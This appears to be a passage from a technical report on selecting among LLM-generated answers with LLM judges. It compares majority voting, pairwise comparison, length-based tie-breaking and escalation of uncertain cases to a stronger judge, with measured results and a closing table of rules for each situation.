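Majority voting works when the software can tell whether two answers agree. On DeepSeek-Math's answers to the MATH problems, the most common final answer was right 25.68% of the time. Majority voting needs no judge, and it did slightly better than SFR-Judge 70B's single ratings, at 24.87%. Comparing every pair of answers did better still, at 29.68%.

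That advantage depended on which model generated the answers. SFR-Judge 70B's pairwise picks scored higher than majority voting for Llama 3.1 8B (36.71% against 33.08%) but slightly lower for Llama 3.1 70B (51.81% against 52.49%). No judge in JETTS reliably beat majority voting on mathematics.

The software can break a tie by vote, counting the final answers among all the candidates and choosing the tied candidate whose answer is most common. This fails when the generator repeats the same mistake, and it would miss a correct solution that appears only once.

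Length is the easiest feature to measure, but it is a poor tie-breaker. Landesberg tried a length correction that broke ties and slightly improved the picks, but it made pairwise rankings of the answers less reliable. A developer would also have to decide whether to prefer longer or shorter answers, and the right choice may vary with the request.

A rule that picks longer answers can look better than it is on a test whose labels are also biased towards length. AlpacaEval therefore has a second, length-adjusted score. With pairwise comparison, SFR-Judge 70B raised Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary score from 27.26% to 40.54% and its adjusted score from 25.33% to 37.20%, so most of that gain did not come from picking longer answers. A length rule should also improve the adjusted score.

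### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can also decide the clear cases and send close ones to a stronger judge or a person. The usual sign of a close case is a small margin between the best and second-best scores. Nearly all of GPT-5's top scores were tied, so this margin was almost always zero and could not be used to pick out the cases that most needed a second judgment.

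Landesberg tested the plan with a perfect helper, which always picked the best answer according to the reference label. The helper had access to a quarter of 500 prompts.

| How the software chose prompts for the helper | Average label | Share of the possible gain over random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated interval | 0.808 | 26% |
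| Best possible choice | 0.836 | 100% |

For the third row, the judge gave each score with a 95% interval, such as 85 with a range of 75 to 92. A wide interval indicates uncertainty, and two prompts with tied scores can have intervals of very different widths. Including the interval takes about 21 output tokens instead of six. The spread of repeated ratings was as closely related to the gain from asking for help as the interval width was, but measuring it requires several calls per answer.

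The intervals worked better for a reason that goes beyond ties. The expected gain from asking for help is

> probability that the judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

A prompt is worth sending only if the judge's chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss when it is wrong, is large. If the judge is uncertain between two nearly equal answers, it may well pick the worse one, but the loss is tiny. Wider intervals were associated with slightly more errors and, more strongly, with larger losses when the judge was wrong. The expected gain from sending a prompt was 3.6 times as large for the fifth of prompts with the widest intervals as for the fifth with the narrowest.

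The intervals contained the label 74% of the time instead of 95%, but they only had to put the prompts in a useful order. Even so, they captured just a quarter of the possible gain. The correlation between interval width and gain was 0.26 in the main sample and 0.10 in another sample of 300 prompts.

Asking a judge how confident it is in a pairwise verdict also works better than inferring its confidence from token probabilities. On 490 pairs, Landesberg compared the judge's token probability for "A" with the probability it gave when asked how likely A was to be better. Both were overconfident, but the stated probabilities were more accurate. A was better only 61% of the time where the token probability averaged 0.98, and 76% of the time where the stated probability averaged 0.88.

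A real helper makes mistakes, and it may share some with the first judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested an arrangement in which a cheap classifier called Jev judged first and a language model took over when Jev's confidence was low. On 5,003 verdicts about whether, or how well, a text met a given criterion, this arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. With more expensive language models as helpers, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

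Overlapping errors were the main reason. On the mistakes Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. Rao and Callison-Burch studied verdicts on single texts, not choices among candidates, but the same limit applies to selection, because a stronger judge can improve a choice only if it is right where the first judge is wrong. Sending it only the doubtful cases may still cost less than using it for every case.

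### Which rule suits which situation

A developer with stored scores and reference labels can apply each rule that needs no judge calls to the same tied sets and compute its recovery at no extra cost. Pairwise comparison needs new judge calls, but testing it on a few hundred prompts costs little compared with using it on all live traffic.

| Situation | Rule to try first |
| --- | --- |
| The software can match final answers, as in mathematics | Take the most common final answer, and use the judge only if the vote is tied |
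| Few answers tie, and the judge compares pairs accurately | Compare the tied answers in both orders |
| Most answers tie, and the judge compares pairs accurately | Run a Swiss tournament or a knockout, with specific criteria |
| More judge calls are too expensive | Keep the greedy answer if it is in the tied set, otherwise draw at random |
| A person or a better judge can check some prompts | Send those with the widest stated intervals |
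| The judge's comparisons are barely better than chance | Use the greedy answer, or find another judge |
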